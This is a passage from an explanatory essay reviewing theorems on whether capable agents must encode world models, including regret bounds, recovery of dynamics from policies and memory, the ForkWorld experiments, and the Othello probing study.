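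The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that it covers agents that don't know as well, because an agent that succeeds without this information could be given it, ignore it, and still succeed. This is correct, but few such agents may exist. A mouse that doesn't know m can't have low regret both at m = 0, where only the left can succeed, and at m = 1, where the right is much better, because it has to make the same choice in both cases.

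### Many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues keep the dynamics fixed and vary the goal. In terms of basins, they study many target sets under one θ, whereas a family-wide basin concerns one target under many values of θ.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, the agent has to take a certain action in a certain state ten times. Before it starts, it must choose as its goal that a particular next state follows either at most r times or more than r times. If that state follows with probability 0.7, the best agent chooses "more than r" up to r = 6 and "at most r" from r = 7. An observer can infer from this switch that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more attempts narrow the range.

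Let P be the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. The error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Here n is the largest number of successive subgoals for which the agent is competent, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success can fall short of the best possible. With P = 0.5, n = 201 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent with half the best possible chance of success can therefore still have a policy that determines the dynamics quite accurately, if it can pursue goals with many subgoals.

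In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But they also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need a model, because it has to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely each one is.

A robot with an accurate model of a carpeted room could achieve every goal there and still fall over on ice. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in one environment. Suppose a room's temperature and its thermometer reading change together. To plan in that room, an agent only has to predict both from the previous state and its action. To adapt after someone jams the thermometer, it also has to know that the temperature causes the reading and not the reverse.

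*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to stochastic policies and partially observed environments. It also notes that the goals in the original proof only require the agent to judge which event is more likely when it moves at random, not to move intelligently around the world. The proof therefore relies more on the agent's ability to predict than to steer.

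### What memory must hold when nobody names the environment

Yamin and colleagues study policies that have to work without knowing θ, as the family-wide basin requires. Suppose two environments require different actions in the same state, and every near-optimal policy reaches that state at a particular time with probability at least ρ. Let g be the smallest loss from taking a wrong action there, and let ε be the agent's largest regret in either environment. Ignoring the discounting of later rewards, they proved that

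difference between the two memory distributions ≥ 1 − 2ε/(ρg).

The difference is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the two environments' probabilities for any set of memory contents. The proof uses the policy's choosing its action based on its memory and goal. If the memory distributions were identical, the actions would be too, and no action is right in both environments.

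For example, suppose a hidden setting may swap a robot's up and down controls. The robot can test its controls while it waits for a gate that opens only at step 20. It must then go up to earn a reward of 1. If its regret is at most 0.1 under both settings, it must be at the gate with probability at least 0.9, so its memory distributions for the two settings must differ by at least 0.78.

Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in ForkWorld, a simulated corridor that ends in a fork. The agent receives the location of its goal, which is at the end of the upper or lower arm, but a hidden setting may swap its vertical controls. A memoryless agent succeeded 19% of the time, although one that committed to an arm would succeed 50% of the time. An agent that received the last three steps as input succeeded 88% of the time, and a recurrent one 78%. The recurrent agent did no better when it also received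 the hidden setting, so its failures probably came from training difficulties.

A classifier trained to predict the setting from the agents' internal activity at the fork was 48% accurate for every agent on the first visit. On later visits, it was 97–100% accurate for the agents with memory and 50% accurate for the memoryless one.

These results illustrate the theorem but don't test it, because no agent in ForkWorld can satisfy its conditions. The theorem measures regret against an agent that knows the setting, and such an agent passes the fork only once. The corridor looks the same under both settings, so even an agent with memory can't tell them apart on a first visit. In the gate example, however, the robot can test its controls before the choice that matters.

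Separating two environments in memory requires much less than modelling them. Yamin and colleagues also proved that an observer can recover the approximate dynamics from the agent's memory, but only under the stronger assumption that the memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would do on a set of probe goals. Each probe goal in effect measures the probability of some outcome at the next step. This assumption nearly contains the conclusion, since a memory with enough information for all these predictions already amounts to a model of the next step.

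*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only low average regret, but it measures regret on bets about outcomes instead of on steering. The agent predicts whether an outcome will follow a prescribed sequence of actions, and its prediction doesn't affect the environment. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the outcome has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. If both histories leave the same contents in memory, the agent wins half of its bets on average, when it could have won 90%. Its success rate is then 44% below the achievable rate, and an agent with a smaller shortfall must remember something that distinguishes the histories.

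An agent that bets perfectly makes the same bet whether an outcome has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9, and Nayebi proved that an observer generally can't recover such probabilities from the bets alone. The observer can estimate them by asking the agent to choose between the outcome and lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An agent's need to represent these probabilities therefore depends on the questions in the test.

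### Recovery that needs less than a model

None of these theorems applies to every policy with a wide basin. If reward depends only on reaching zero eventually, the rule u = −2x has no regret in the scalar system for any a strictly between 1 and 3, although its actions reveal nothing about a. Richens and Everitt explicitly exclude cases like this by assuming that the best policy depends on the environment.

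A stricter standard of performance changes the result for the same family. If the policy earns reward only by reaching zero in a single step, the best action is −a·x, and an observer can calculate a by dividing the action by −x. The policy must therefore distinguish every value of a.

Nussbaum's policy for reversible controls lies between these extremes. With a = 1, the state can settle at zero only if the final gain has the opposite sign to b. The policy's memory therefore has to distinguish positive b from negative b. But an observer who sees only a final gain of −5 can infer only that b is at least 0.2.

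### Recoverable models and models in use

A system may not use a model even where a theorem guarantees that an observer can recover one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. A large enough lookup table satisfies the theorem's conditions. An observer could calculate the dynamics from the table's entries, but choosing actions by looking them up involves no prediction. So these theorems don't prove the agent structure conjecture.

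A system could also plan without storing a single overall model. It could repeatedly generate a model that fits its observations, use it to improve its plan slightly, and discard it. An engineer who searched the system's memory for one best model of the world would therefore not find one.

Evidence that a system uses an internal model has to come from changing something inside the system. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the experimenters altered its internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for boards outside the range of its training. This shows that the network used a representation of the state, but showing that it used a model of the dynamics would need a separate test.

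The proposed measurement of a walking robot's basin uses a test of this kind when it swaps the robot's memory, but a policy that only switches between two gains could also pass. A harder test would give the robot a goal not covered in training, such as walking backwards with a heavy load. A robot that plans with a model of its dynamics could work out how to do this without further training, while a policy that only selects among learned gaits would probably fail.
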